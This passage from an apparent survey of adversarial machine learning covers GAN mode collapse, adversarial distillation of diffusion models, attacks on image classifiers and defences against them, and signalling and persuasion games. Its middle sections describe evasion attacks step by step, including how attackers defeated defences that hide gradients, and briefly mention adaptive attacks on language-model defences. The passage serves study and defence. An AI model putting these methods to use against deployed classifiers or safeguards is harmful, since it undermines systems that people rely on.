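A generator may also learn to produce only a few kinds of item, a failure known as mode collapse. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* reports that complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, as when a generator produces several views of the same dog.

This can happen in the example of circles and squares. When half of the forgeries are circles, the best predictor rates a circle at 0.62 and a square at 0.29. If the predictor then stays fixed while the generator improves, the generator does best by making only circles. Once retrained on these forgeries, the predictor rates squares at 1, so the generator switches to making only squares. The predictor's next update makes circles rate higher again, and the cycle continues without settling at 80% circles.

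The cause is the order of play. In the intended solution, the generator commits first and allows for the predictor's best response, so it has to match the whole distribution. If the predictor commits first, the generator only has to find the item that the predictor rates highest. Updating both networks at once does not clearly favour either order, and according to the tutorial it often behaves as if the predictor had committed first.

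One remedy, minibatch features, lets the predictor compare each item with others in the same batch. A picture of a dog may look realistic on its own but suspicious beside fifteen similar ones. Another, unrolling, trains the generator against the predictor as it would be after its next few updates. With enough updates included, making only circles would lead to a V of −1.237, which is worse for the generator than the −1.386 it can get by matching the data. Fully training the predictor takes tens of thousands of steps, but the tutorial cites experiments in which unrolling ten steps or fewer noticeably reduced the problem.

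### A simpler design in 2025

By 2025, GANs had accumulated many such fixes, and few researchers understood why all of them worked. Huang and colleagues replaced them with a new payoff and built a simpler model, R3GAN, around it. The predictor scores a genuine item and a forgery, and its loss is ln(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the genuine item's score minus the forgery's.

In the original game, the generator can do well by moving all its forgeries just past a single boundary between real and fake, even if they end up in the same place. A payoff that compares each forgery with different genuine items makes this less rewarding. But Huang and colleagues proved that training with this paired payoff alone does not always converge, so they added gradient penalties. They tested combinations of payoff and penalties on a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image and counted how many kinds each generator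 learned to produce.

| Payoff | Penalty on genuine items only | Penalty on genuine items and forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Training failed | 693 |
| Paired | Training failed | 1,000 |

Training with the paired payoff provably converges with only one of the two penalties, but the proof applies only when training starts near the equilibrium. Early in training, a penalty on genuine items does little to control how the predictor responds to forgeries that look nothing like them.

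Huang and colleagues then rebuilt StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, in stages and tested it on photographs of faces. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares features that an image classifier extracts from real and generated images; lower scores are better. After a fixed amount of training, StyleGAN2 scored 7.52. Removing its special features raised the score to 12.46, the new payoff lowered it only to 11.65, and more modern network designs lowered it to 7.05. Most of the improvement in this test therefore came from the networks, although Huang and colleagues argue that the stable payoff made the new designs possible. With full training, R3GAN scored 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

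R3GAN also compared well with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. On small images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it scored 2.09 with one pass through its network, while a leading diffusion model scored 2.23 with 79 passes. R3GAN's images were slightly less varied, with a recall of 0.59 against about 0.63 for many diffusion models. Huang and colleagues did not test it on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text.

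FID can be misleading. StyleGAN-XL scored 1.52 on the same images, but its predictor, unlike R3GAN's, used a classifier already trained on ImageNet. FID relies on such a classifier too, and earlier research found that this kind of overlap improves scores without making images look better to people.

*Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) used R3GAN to generate images of embryos, for which data are limited. But GANs are no longer the main way to generate images. Goodfellow told Bauman that methods that train without a second network had superseded them, though many image generators still included adversarial training.

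### Making diffusion models faster

One such use is to reduce the number of steps in a diffusion model. In distillation, a student model learns to do in one or a few steps what its teacher does in many. If several images would fit the same starting noise equally well, a student that minimises its average error may produce a blurry blend of them. Adversarial distillation adds a predictor that compares the student's outputs with real images or with the teacher's outputs, and can easily detect blurry ones.

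*Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) surveys several versions. ADD makes this comparison on the finished pixels and adds guidance from the teacher. Its successor, LADD, compares features from a diffusion network instead. NitroFusion chooses among several predictors according to how much noise remains, and APT extends the approach to generating video in one step.

These methods usually combine the adversarial payoff with others, but *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) used it alone. Its one-step students, distilled from the image generators SDXL and SD3.5-M, had FID scores of 11.03 and 13.73, better than those of their many-step teachers. Training took a fraction of the computing power of distribution matching, which corrects the student by comparing the distribution of its outputs with the teacher's.

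ROAD's predictor uses a random mixture of image features. When Li and colleagues kept the mixture fixed, quality declined in long training runs, which they attribute to the generator and the predictor adapting to that mixture. Drawing a new mixture from time to time kept the randomness effective.

Adversarial training is still difficult for video, where a model also has to keep movement consistent between frames. *AAD-1* (2026) found that earlier one-step methods trained unstably and produced videos that lost their motion. It therefore begins with distribution matching and introduces the adversarial payoff only once the student can produce reasonable videos. Its predictor judges the whole video, so it can detect a lack of movement that would not show in any single frame. *Adaptive Video Distillation* (2026) credits adversarial payoffs with sharper textures but does not use them. It combines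 distribution matching with direct comparisons between real videos and the student's reconstructions of them.

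## Images altered to fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually only slightly, so that a trained model gives the wrong output. Most research uses photographs. The predictor is an image classifier, a program that labels pictures by what they show, and the generator is an attacker who starts with a real picture and changes its pixels. The attacker moves second, after the classifier has been trained and no longer changes. The attacker can usually make any change within a limit without penalty, and researchers set the limit low enough that people should still label the picture the same way.

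### Two discoveries in 2013

In 2005, Lowd and Meek worked out how to get past linear filters. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) extended such attacks to any classifier whose score varies smoothly with its input. The attacker calculates how a small change to each feature would affect the score, moves the item a short step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and repeats this until the changes reach the allowed limit. This procedure, gradient descent, is also the standard way to train neural networks.

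The attack was first shown on a linear classifier, which mistook an altered handwritten 3 for a 7 even though the digit looked only slightly like a 7. A more practical test used PDF files, some carrying malware. The classifiers counted about 100 keywords that describe a file's parts. Removing keywords could break the file, so the attacker could only add them. Against a linear classifier that wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files, 5 to 10 additions almost always got a malicious file through. An attacker who could not see the classifier did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files that the real classifier had labelled.

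Neural networks seemed much more resistant to the attack only because their scores were almost flat far from the boundary between the two classes, so the attack had no slope to follow and stopped early. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, the attack succeeded against neural networks much more often.

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the same weakness in large image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which introduced the name "adversarial examples". They chose a wrong label for a picture and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give that label. The search succeeded for every picture they tried. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labeled every altered picture an ostrich, although people could hardly see what had changed.

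Random noise does far less damage than changes designed to fool the classifier. On a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, designed changes of typically 0.063 per pixel reduced a small digit-reading network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as large made digits hard for people to read, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

Many adversarial examples also fool networks that the attacker never examined, even some trained on different pictures. Digits altered to fool a network with 200 units in each of two layers also fooled a network with 100 units per layer 20.3% of the time, whereas larger random changes never did. An attacker can therefore use one classifier to prepare pictures that fool another.

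### Many small changes that add up

Some researchers thought altered images fool neural networks because the networks compute complicated, sharply curved functions. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that even a linear classifier can be fooled this way if its input has enough features.

Take a picture of 10,000 pixels and a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.01, which is about two and a half of the 255 steps between black and white. To lower the score, the attacker darkens each pixel with a positive weight and brightens each pixel with a negative one. Each pixel then lowers the score by only 0.0001, but the total is:

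10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

If the classifier labels a picture "cat" when its score is above zero, a picture that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4 and loses that label. In general, the score moves by εmn, where ε is the limit per pixel, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels.

If the attacker instead chose the direction of each change by tossing a coin, most of the effects would cancel out. The typical shift would be 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundredth as large, which is why random noise has so little effect.

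The form of the limit also affects how the attacker spreads changes across the image. If each pixel has a separate limit, the attacker changes every pixel by the full amount allowed, even where the weight is small. The sender in Brückner and Scheffer's spam game instead made changes in proportion to the weights.

The linear explanation must also assume that the classifier's boundary lies unusually close to ordinary pictures. An ordinary picture's score adds up over thousands of pixels, just as the effect of the alteration does, so it could be much larger than that effect. If cats typically scored 20 and dogs −20, a shift of 1 would rarely change the classification. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin made a similar objection in 2016.

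Goodfellow and colleagues used their explanation to design a quick attack on neural networks, the fast gradient sign method. It treats the network as linear near the original image, calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's loss, and changes every pixel in that direction by the maximum amount allowed. With a maximum of 0.25, which leaves handwritten digits readable, one neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. That such a crude method works is good evidence that networks behave fairly linearly over short distances.

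### Training against the worst change

The same researchers also trained the network on attacked pictures. At each step, half of the training loss came from pictures altered to fool the current version of the network. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network was trained on random noise of the same size instead, the error rate stayed between 86% and 90%. But the test used the same one-step attack as the training, and an attacker can take more steps.

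Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards deep learning models resistant to adversarial attacks*, treated adversarial training as a minimax problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here θ is the classifier's weights, x is a picture, y is its correct label and δ is the attacker's change to the picture. L measures how badly the classifier does, and E is an average over pictures. The inner maximization finds the most harmful change for the current weights, and the outer minimization finds the weights that make the average harm smallest. This is a zero-sum version of the Stackelberg game, with the classifier as leader.

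A neural network has far too many possible changes to check, so training uses an approximate search called projected gradient descent. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used these settings, with colour values from 0 to 255:

1. Change each colour value in the picture by a random amount of up to 8.
2. Calculate the direction in which each value would raise the loss, and move the value by 2 in that direction.
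3. Bring back any value that is now more than 8 from its original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 10 moves.
5. Adjust the classifier's weights slightly to lower its loss on the altered picture.

Each round of this training takes about nine times as much computing as an ordinary one.

Danskin's theorem justifies the last step for smooth functions, even though the worst change depends on the weights and may be different after the adjustment. If the search has found the worst change, a small enough adjustment that reduces the loss on that change also reduces the worst-case loss. Madry and colleagues relied on this result, and the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during their training.

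The theorem does not help if the search misses the worst change. Suppose a classifier has one weight, θ, and the attacker has two possible changes, which produce losses of 2 + θ and 3 − θ. At θ = 0 the second produces the larger loss, so training should raise θ. At θ = 0.5 the worst loss has fallen from 3 to 2.5. If the search finds only the first change, training lowers θ instead. At θ = −0.5 the measured loss has fallen from 2 to 1.5, but the true worst loss has risen from 3 to 3.5.

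In practice, the search finds a very harmful change but doesn't prove that it is the worst, and many networks have sharp corners where the theorem's smoothness condition fails. Madry and colleagues found that searches from many random starting points reached similar losses, which suggests that further searches of this kind would gain little. They therefore proposed security against a "first-order adversary", an attacker who uses only slopes, as a realistic goal. Their finding is empirical and covers only the networks they trained, and good results on training pictures may not carry over to new ones.

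### Scores on the standard test

The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as ships, frogs and horses. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. RobustBench, a public ranking, tests each classifier with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of pictures it still gets right after all four attacks, and its clean accuracy is the share it gets right when the pictures are unaltered. The table gives some results from the April 2026 ranking.

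| Training | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial, by Madry and colleagues | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial, with extra unlabelled pictures | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Adversarial, with 50 million synthetic pictures | 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Adversarial, with 300 million synthetic pictures | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2018 method has stood up well to later attacks. In the original paper, the strongest attack with full knowledge of the network reduced its accuracy to 45.8%, and its current score is less than two points lower. The classifier by Bartoldson and colleagues has had the highest score since 2024. Even so, about one in five of the test pictures are ones it classifies correctly when unaltered but misclassifies after an attacker alters them.

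The robust network's clean accuracy is only about one point below that of the ordinary network in the table, but the ordinary network is smaller and did not have 300 million extra pictures to learn from. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared robust classifiers with ordinary ones of the same design. The robust classifiers' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, and 8.5 on the larger photographs of ImageNet. The best ordinary classifier scores 99.5% on CIFAR-10, nearly six points above the most robust one.

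Adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it cut the error rate on unaltered handwritten digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Digits are much easier to classify than photographs, and a network can learn to resist small changes to them without losing much accuracy on unaltered ones.

Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is an upper bound, because a stronger attack could lower it. A few classifiers come with a proof that no change within the limit can alter their answer on a given picture. One from 2020 has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and scores 32.64% against the attacks, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. However, its accuracy on unaltered pictures is only 44.73%.

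Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data to estimate the highest robust accuracy this approach could reach. Their formula predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 calculations, compared with somewhat more than 10^21 for their best model. They extrapolated a long way from one family of networks and one training method, so the prediction may not hold for a better method.

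In a small study, people looked at altered pictures and judged that about one in ten no longer fitted its original label, including a horse they no longer recognised as a horse. The test counts a classifier as wrong if it doesn't recognise the horse either, although the correct answer has arguably changed. People would therefore score only about 90% on the test, and a classifier that scored 100% would be agreeing with labels that people reject.

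### Fragile patterns that really do predict the label

The linear explanation shows how many small changes can together have a large effect, but not why training produces weights that make this possible. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that pictures contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that do help predict the label. Ordinary training rewards the use of any pattern that improves accuracy, so the classifier learns to rely on these too. An attacker can then replace the faint patterns of a dog with those of a cat while the picture still looks like a dog to people.

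Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Take an ordinary classifier and a set of training pictures.
2. Alter each picture slightly so that the classifier gives it a chosen wrong label, such as "cat" for a dog.
3. Relabel the altered picture with that wrong label, so that the training set now contains what people see as a dog with the label "cat".
4. Train a new classifier on these pictures alone, then test it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

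To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled throughout. Yet a second classifier trained on it, with the wrong labels chosen at random, scored 63.3% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test, where guessing would score 10%. If the alterations were meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the second should have learned nothing useful about unaltered images.

In a harder version, each kind of object always received the same wrong label, so that every dog, for example, was labeled a horse. A classifier that learned from the visible shapes would then call real dogs horses and score close to zero. The new classifier scored 43.7%, so it must have learned mainly from the faint patterns. This is better evidence than the version with random labels, where Gabriel Goh found that some visible patterns had leaked in because the alterations slightly strengthened the visible signs of the chosen label. He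 found no such leak in the harder version.

In one of several replies published by the online journal *Distill*, Eric Wallace pointed out that a classifier can also learn from another classifier's ordinary mistakes. If a half-trained network mislabels a picture of a dog as a cat, a second network trained on such errors can recover some of what the first has learned. This suggests another way to describe the experiment, in which the first classifier passes on its knowledge through its labels. Even so, the altered pictures carry usable information about real ones.

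Preetum Nakkiran made a different kind of adversarial example, which fooled one network but did not transfer to others. Classifiers trained on these pictures with their wrong labels learned nothing useful about ordinary pictures, so at least some adversarial examples are bugs. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that their argument only required some adversarial examples to come from real patterns. They added that the failure of Nakkiran's examples to transfer supported their argument, because networks trained on similar pictures should share real patterns but not accidental faults.

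Later work still recognizes both kinds. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for samples that exploit weaknesses specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many faint patterns are less strange than they look. Some are accidents of the dataset, but others are small parts of patterns that people also use, and look meaningless only in isolation.

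Earlier experiments that Bartoldson and colleagues review found that pictures altered to fool a robust classifier are more likely to fool people than pictures altered to fool an ordinary one. If adversarial training makes a network stop relying on faint patterns, an attacker has to change the visible ones, which people also rely on. This fits the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues well and also explains why robust classifiers lose accuracy on unaltered images, since the faint patterns were helping them.

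A newer explanation is that classifiers accept far too wide a range of pictures as a given object, such as a cat. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) altered random noise until a network was at least 90% confident that it showed a given object, then measured how many independent ways the resulting pictures could vary. For CIFAR-10, where each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, the pictures that an ordinary network confidently classified as one kind of object varied in about 3,060 ways, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for real photographs of it. If the pictures classified as cats fill almost the whole space of possible pictures, any picture of a dog must be close to one of them.

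The researchers confirmed across 18 networks that the fewer ways a network's pictures could vary, the more robust the network tended to be. They also tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, and found that the pictures it matched to a string of gibberish varied in as many ways as those it matched to a real description. But their method starts with noise, which varies in almost every possible way. If a small alteration is enough to make noise pass as a cat, the final pictures will vary almost as much as the noise did. The measurement may therefore reflect a network's vulnerability to small alterations rather than reveal the cause of that vulnerability.

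### The advantage of moving second

An attacker who has seen the classifier can always do at least as well as one who has to commit first, because the informed attacker can still make whatever change the other would have made. The gap can be large. Suppose a designer has two classifiers for the same picture, and the attacker has two possible changes within the limit:

| | Change 1 | Change 2 |
|---|---|---|
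| Classifier A | Wrong | Right |
| Classifier B | Right | Wrong |

This game is matching pennies. An attacker who knows which classifier is in use always succeeds, but if the designer secretly tosses a fair coin to choose the classifier for each picture, the attacker can succeed only half the time.

Choosing between two classifiers by coin toss lowers the error rate only if, on some pictures, an attacker can fool either classifier but no single change fools both. Suppose an attacker can fool either classifier on the same 60% of pictures. If one change always fools both, the error rate stays at 60%. If one change fools both on only a third of those pictures, or 20% of the total, the attacker succeeds half the time on the other 40%, and the error rate falls to 40%. If the attacker can instead fool each classifier on a different half of the pictures, the error rate averages 50% with or without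 the coin toss.

In *Randomization matters* (2020), Rafael Pinot and colleagues studied an attacker who also prefers to change the image as little as possible. They proved that the game has no equilibrium in which neither side randomises, and that under mild conditions, for any deterministic classifier, some randomised one does better. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021), Laurent Meunier and colleagues let both sides randomise. Moving second then gives at most an arbitrarily small advantage, as long as the second player sees only the other's probabilities and not the outcome of the draw.

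Lucas Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues (2023) later proved that, with two labels and a fixed limit on the attacker, some deterministic classifier is at least as robust as any randomised one. That classifier may be more complex than those the designer started with. In this setting, randomness can make a restricted set of classifiers more robust, as in the example with A and B, but a designer with a wider choice might not need it.

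Randomisation also protects less when the attacker can try again. If the classifier makes a new random draw for each attempt, an altered picture that works half the time will fail ten times in a row only about once in a thousand. Randomised classifiers are hard to test, too. Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag showed in 2022 that tests using the usual attacks had overestimated the robustness of several, and that under a better attack they were more vulnerable than a single classifier with ordinary adversarial training.

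### A generator for a whole class of classifiers

An attacker may have to move first, without seeing the classifier or sending it test pictures. Joey Bose and colleagues studied this case in *Adversarial Example Games* (2020). Their generator is a neural network that takes a real picture and outputs an altered version within the limit. During training, it plays against a classifier of the same general design as the likely target. The classifier learns to label the altered pictures correctly, while the generator learns to make it mislabel them.

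The set-up resembles a generative adversarial network, but the classifier classifies each picture by what it shows instead of whether it is genuine, and the designer keeps the generator to attack other classifiers. Because the two train together, the generator can't rely on the faults of one particular network, which the classifier will correct. It has to find changes that still work after the classifier has adapted.

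Bose and colleagues proved that the game has an equilibrium, at which no classifier in the class can have a lower loss on the generator's altered pictures than the one that trained against them. For example, if the trained classifier gets 30% of the pictures wrong, any other in the class will typically get at least 30% wrong. The guarantee assumes an ideally trained generator and does not extend to classifiers of other designs. In tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the method fooled unseen classifiers more often than earlier attacks that also worked without test pictures.

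The proof shows a use for the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues had noticed by chance. It also suggests that transfer works so often because networks of similar design, trained on similar pictures, have few good alternatives to using the same patterns.

### Defences that attackers learned to defeat

Many researchers have proposed defences other than adversarial training, often with impressive results against existing attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine such defences from a single conference. Seven worked at least partly by depriving the attacker of a useful slope, the same effect that had protected the neural networks in the PDF experiment. The three researchers defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

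One such defence rounds each pixel value before classifying the picture. If it rounds to the nearest tenth, then 0.53 and 0.54 both become 0.5, so a small change has no effect and the slope is zero. The attacker can get round this by including the rounding when calculating the classifier's answer but ignoring it when calculating the slope. The resulting direction is slightly wrong, but accurate enough to use. Other defences make random changes to each picture, and the attacker can average the slope over many of these changes. The method of Madry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not depend on hiding the slope, withstood the attacks.

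Researchers responded by testing their defences against attacks tailored to them, but this proved hard to do well. Florian Tramèr and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen defences they examined, although most of the designers had tried such tests. The same year, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack so that everyone could at least run the same strong set of attacks. They tested it on more than 50 published classifiers and found lower robust accuracy than reported for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points.

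Designers can unintentionally tune a defence to a fixed set of attacks. RobustBench therefore also records the best result of any attack adapted to a particular defence. The table shows three cases in which designers added a component to an adversarially trained classifier. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals, and a neural ODE block replaces part of the network with a differential equation meant to be stable.

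| Addition | Robust accuracy before | With addition, standard attacks | With addition, adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the 2024 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 classifier | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block on a 2021 classifier | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each classifier with the addition scored higher than the same classifier without it under the standard attacks, but lower under the adapted ones. The higher scores are still cited. In July 2026, Bunzel called the first of these classifiers the most robust, with 75.28%.

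These failures reflect the order of play. Testing a defence against existing attacks shows how it does against an opponent who moved first, but a real attacker moves second and can study the finished defence. In 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found the same problem with language models, where attackers who adapted to published defences defeated most of those tested.

### What real attackers change

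A common objection is that nobody attacks real systems by changing each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Justin Gilmer and colleagues (2018) looked for realistic cases in which an attacker would need a change too small to see, and found none that convinced them. For example, someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of subtly altering how it looks.

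Vorobeychik suggests that researchers choose the form of such limits more out of habit than from any study of threats. Earlier security researchers mostly limited the total change, while those who work on images often limit the largest change to any one pixel.

The pixel limit is too loose because it allows pictures that people no longer recognise, and too strict because it excludes some changes that leave a picture looking the same. For example, moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change the values along a sharp edge by 100 levels or more. A classifier's robust accuracy does not measure how it handles changes outside the limit. *Auto-ART* (2026), a system for testing classifiers, measures the size of a change in three different ways because a classifier can score well on one and fail seriously on another.

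The objection is weaker as a defence of ordinary classifiers. An attacker who is allowed larger changes can still make small ones, so a classifier with 0% accuracy under a tight limit will also have 0% accuracy under any wider limit that includes it. The methods also work for less artificial attacks. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a visibly altered pattern on its shell. People still recognised it as a turtle, but a leading classifier classified it as a rifle from most angles.

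The 2013 PDF experiment is closer to what a criminal would do than the image experiments are. The file format determined which changes the attacker could make, since keywords are easy to add to a PDF and hard to remove. The attacker could also add comments or blank pages, and readers would not have noticed the additions. The search for changes that fool the classifier was otherwise the same as for images, so image research is artificial mainly in which changes it permits.

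Vorobeychik points out that adversarial training works with altered inputs from any source, so a designer could replace that list with a model of how human attackers behave. But the designer would then have to find out what attackers can change and what it costs them, which proved difficult for spam.

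## Liars, lie detectors and computers in disguise

An image classifier judges an altered picture as it would any other, but a person who hears a claim can also consider why someone would want to make it. The predictor then gives less weight to claims the generator has a reason to invent, and the generator takes this into account when choosing what to claim. Game theorists study this problem with signalling games, where the generator is the sender and the predictor is the receiver.

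### What a signal reveals

The generator knows a fact and sends a signal. The predictor sees only the signal, updates its belief about the fact and then acts. The update follows Bayes' rule:

P(fact | signal) = P(fact) × P(signal | fact) / P(signal)

P(fact) is the probability the predictor assigns to the fact before seeing the signal, and P(signal | fact) is how often the generator sends that signal when the fact is true. The predictor therefore needs some idea of the generator's strategy to learn anything from a signal.

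In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the generator chooses its best signal given how the predictor will respond, and the predictor chooses its best action given its belief, which it forms by applying Bayes' rule to the generator's actual strategy. Bayes' rule does not apply to signals that the generator never sends, so the predictor may interpret those in any way.

Suppose 70% of used cars are sound, and only the sellers know which. Buyers will pay 500 more for a car they know to be sound than for one they know to be faulty. A warranty costs the seller 100 if the car is sound and 600 if it is faulty. This produces a separating equilibrium, in which only sellers of sound cars offer a warranty, so buyers can tell the cars apart.

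If a warranty on a faulty car cost only 300, sellers of faulty cars would offer one too. Buyers who saw a warranty would still put the chance of a sound car at 70% and pay up to 350 extra, which covers the cost of the warranty for either kind of seller. As long as buyers assume that a car without a warranty is faulty, no seller gains by not offering one. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which everyone sends the same signal and buyers learn nothing from it. In a partial-pooling equilibrium, some facts have their own signals and others share one.

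### When lying is expensive

Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*, apply this to facts measured on a scale, such as the position of a drone that an attacker misleads with false GPS signals. Let θ be the true value, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The generator reports r, and the predictor settles on an estimate a. Their costs are:

Generator: (a − θ − b)² + k(r − θ)²

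Predictor: (a − θ)²

The generator wants the estimate to be too high by b, and k sets how expensive it is to report a false value.

If the predictor believed every report, the generator would exaggerate by b/(1 + k), which is about 0.11 when b = 1/8 and k = 0.1. But a predictor who expected this would subtract 0.11, so the generator would have to exaggerate more. In the separating equilibrium, the report rises with the true value at a rate of b/(k(r − θ)). When the true value is 0.21, the generator reports about 0.80, and the predictor correctly infers 0.21. The predictor is never deceived, even though every report above zero is false. The generator still lies, despite the penalty, because the predictor would mistake an honest report for an exaggeration of a lower value.

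This can't continue up the whole scale, because no report can be higher than 1. The reports reach 1 when the true value is:

1 − (b/k)(1 − e^(−k/b))

With the same b and k, this cut-off is about 0.31. Raising k to 1 moves it to about 0.87, and lowering k to 1/64 moves it to 0.06. Above the cut-off, different values have to get the same, highest report, and this can start below the cut-off too. So when lying is penalized more heavily, the predictor can learn the exact value over more of the scale.

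Even a generator that always reports 1 may reveal something through its choice of wording. In an example with b = 1/8 and k = 1/64, it uses one message for values below 1/4 and another for values above, so the predictor estimates 1/8 or 5/8. A generator whose true value is 1/4 does best with an estimate of 3/8, which is halfway between the two, so both messages serve it equally well. Generators with lower values do better with the lower estimate, because the higher one would exaggerate their values too much.

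Outside evidence helps the predictor further. In the same example, the predictor runs a test to find which half of the remaining range contains the true value. If the test is right 90% of the time, the predictor's expected loss falls from 0.04 to 0.02. This assumes the generator cannot tamper with the test.

Zhang and Zhu call a range of values "deceivable" if all the values in it share the same signal. But that signal only leaves the predictor uncertain about the value, and its estimates are still right on average.

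### Persuasion without a false statement

The same is true of any signalling game in which the predictor knows the generator's strategy and starts with the right odds. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives:

P(signal) × P(fact | signal) = P(fact) × P(signal | fact)

Summing this over all possible signals leaves P(fact) on the right, because the generator always sends one of them. The predictor's average belief after the signal therefore equals its belief before it. The generator can make the predictor more confident in some cases only by making it less confident in others.

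*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed how much a generator can gain within this limit. In its example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. A judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example by ordering particular forensic tests, and must report the result honestly.

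Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, the judge convicts 30%. The prosecutor does best with a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| Test result | Guilty | Innocent | Chance of guilt | Judge's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 30 | 30 | 50% | Convict |
| Clearing | 0 | 40 | 0% | Acquit |

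The judge knows how the test works and convicts after an incriminating result because guilt is then as likely as innocence. A slightly more accurate test would make guilt more likely. Nobody has made a false statement, yet the conviction rate is 60%, twice the share of defendants who are guilty.

No other investigation could lead to more convictions. The judge's average belief in guilt has to stay at 30%, and each conviction requires a belief of at least 50%, so the conviction rate cannot exceed 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If the judge required 90% certainty, the limit would be one in three. With the test, the judge decides 70 cases out of 100 correctly, the same as if the judge acquitted everyone, but now convicts 30 innocent people instead of freeing 30 guilty ones.

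The prosecutor's success depends on being committed to the test and to reporting its result. Kamenica (2019) notes that such models give the generator more power to commit than other models of communication do. If the prosecutor could make up the result, every report would incriminate the defendant, so the judge would learn nothing and acquit everyone.

*Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) considers a prosecutor who knows that the court convicts 40% of defendants but not how many are guilty. If earlier prosecutors all used the best test, half of those convicted and none of those acquitted were guilty, which is 20% of all defendants. At the other extreme, everyone convicted and almost half of those acquitted were guilty, which is nearly 70%. The prosecutor therefore learns little from the conviction rate alone about how many defendants are guilty.

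The generator can mislead the predictor on average only if the predictor is wrong about the starting odds or the generator's strategy, or reasons badly. Suppose the judge expects the test in the table, but the prosecutor secretly uses one that incriminates 60 of the 70 innocent defendants. The judge still puts the chance of guilt at 50% after an incriminating result and convicts 90 people, only a third of whom are guilty.

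Some models include such mistakes. Zhang and Zhu cite one by Ettinger and colleagues in which bargainers have only a rough idea of each other's strategies. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) describes hypergames, in which each player has their own, possibly mistaken, view of the game.

### How people lie and detect lies

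In many studies of lying, participants run no risk of getting caught. Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, used a game in which liars had to consider whether their opponent would believe them. Both players see a box of red and blue marbles. The generator draws ten marbles out of the predictor's sight and reports how many are red. The predictor accepts the report or rejects it as a lie. In one version, the generator benefits from reporting more red marbles. If it reports r, the points are:

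| Predictor's response | Generator's points | Predictor's points |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the report | r | 10 − r |
| Rejects a lie | −5 | 5 |
| Rejects the truth | r | 5 − r |

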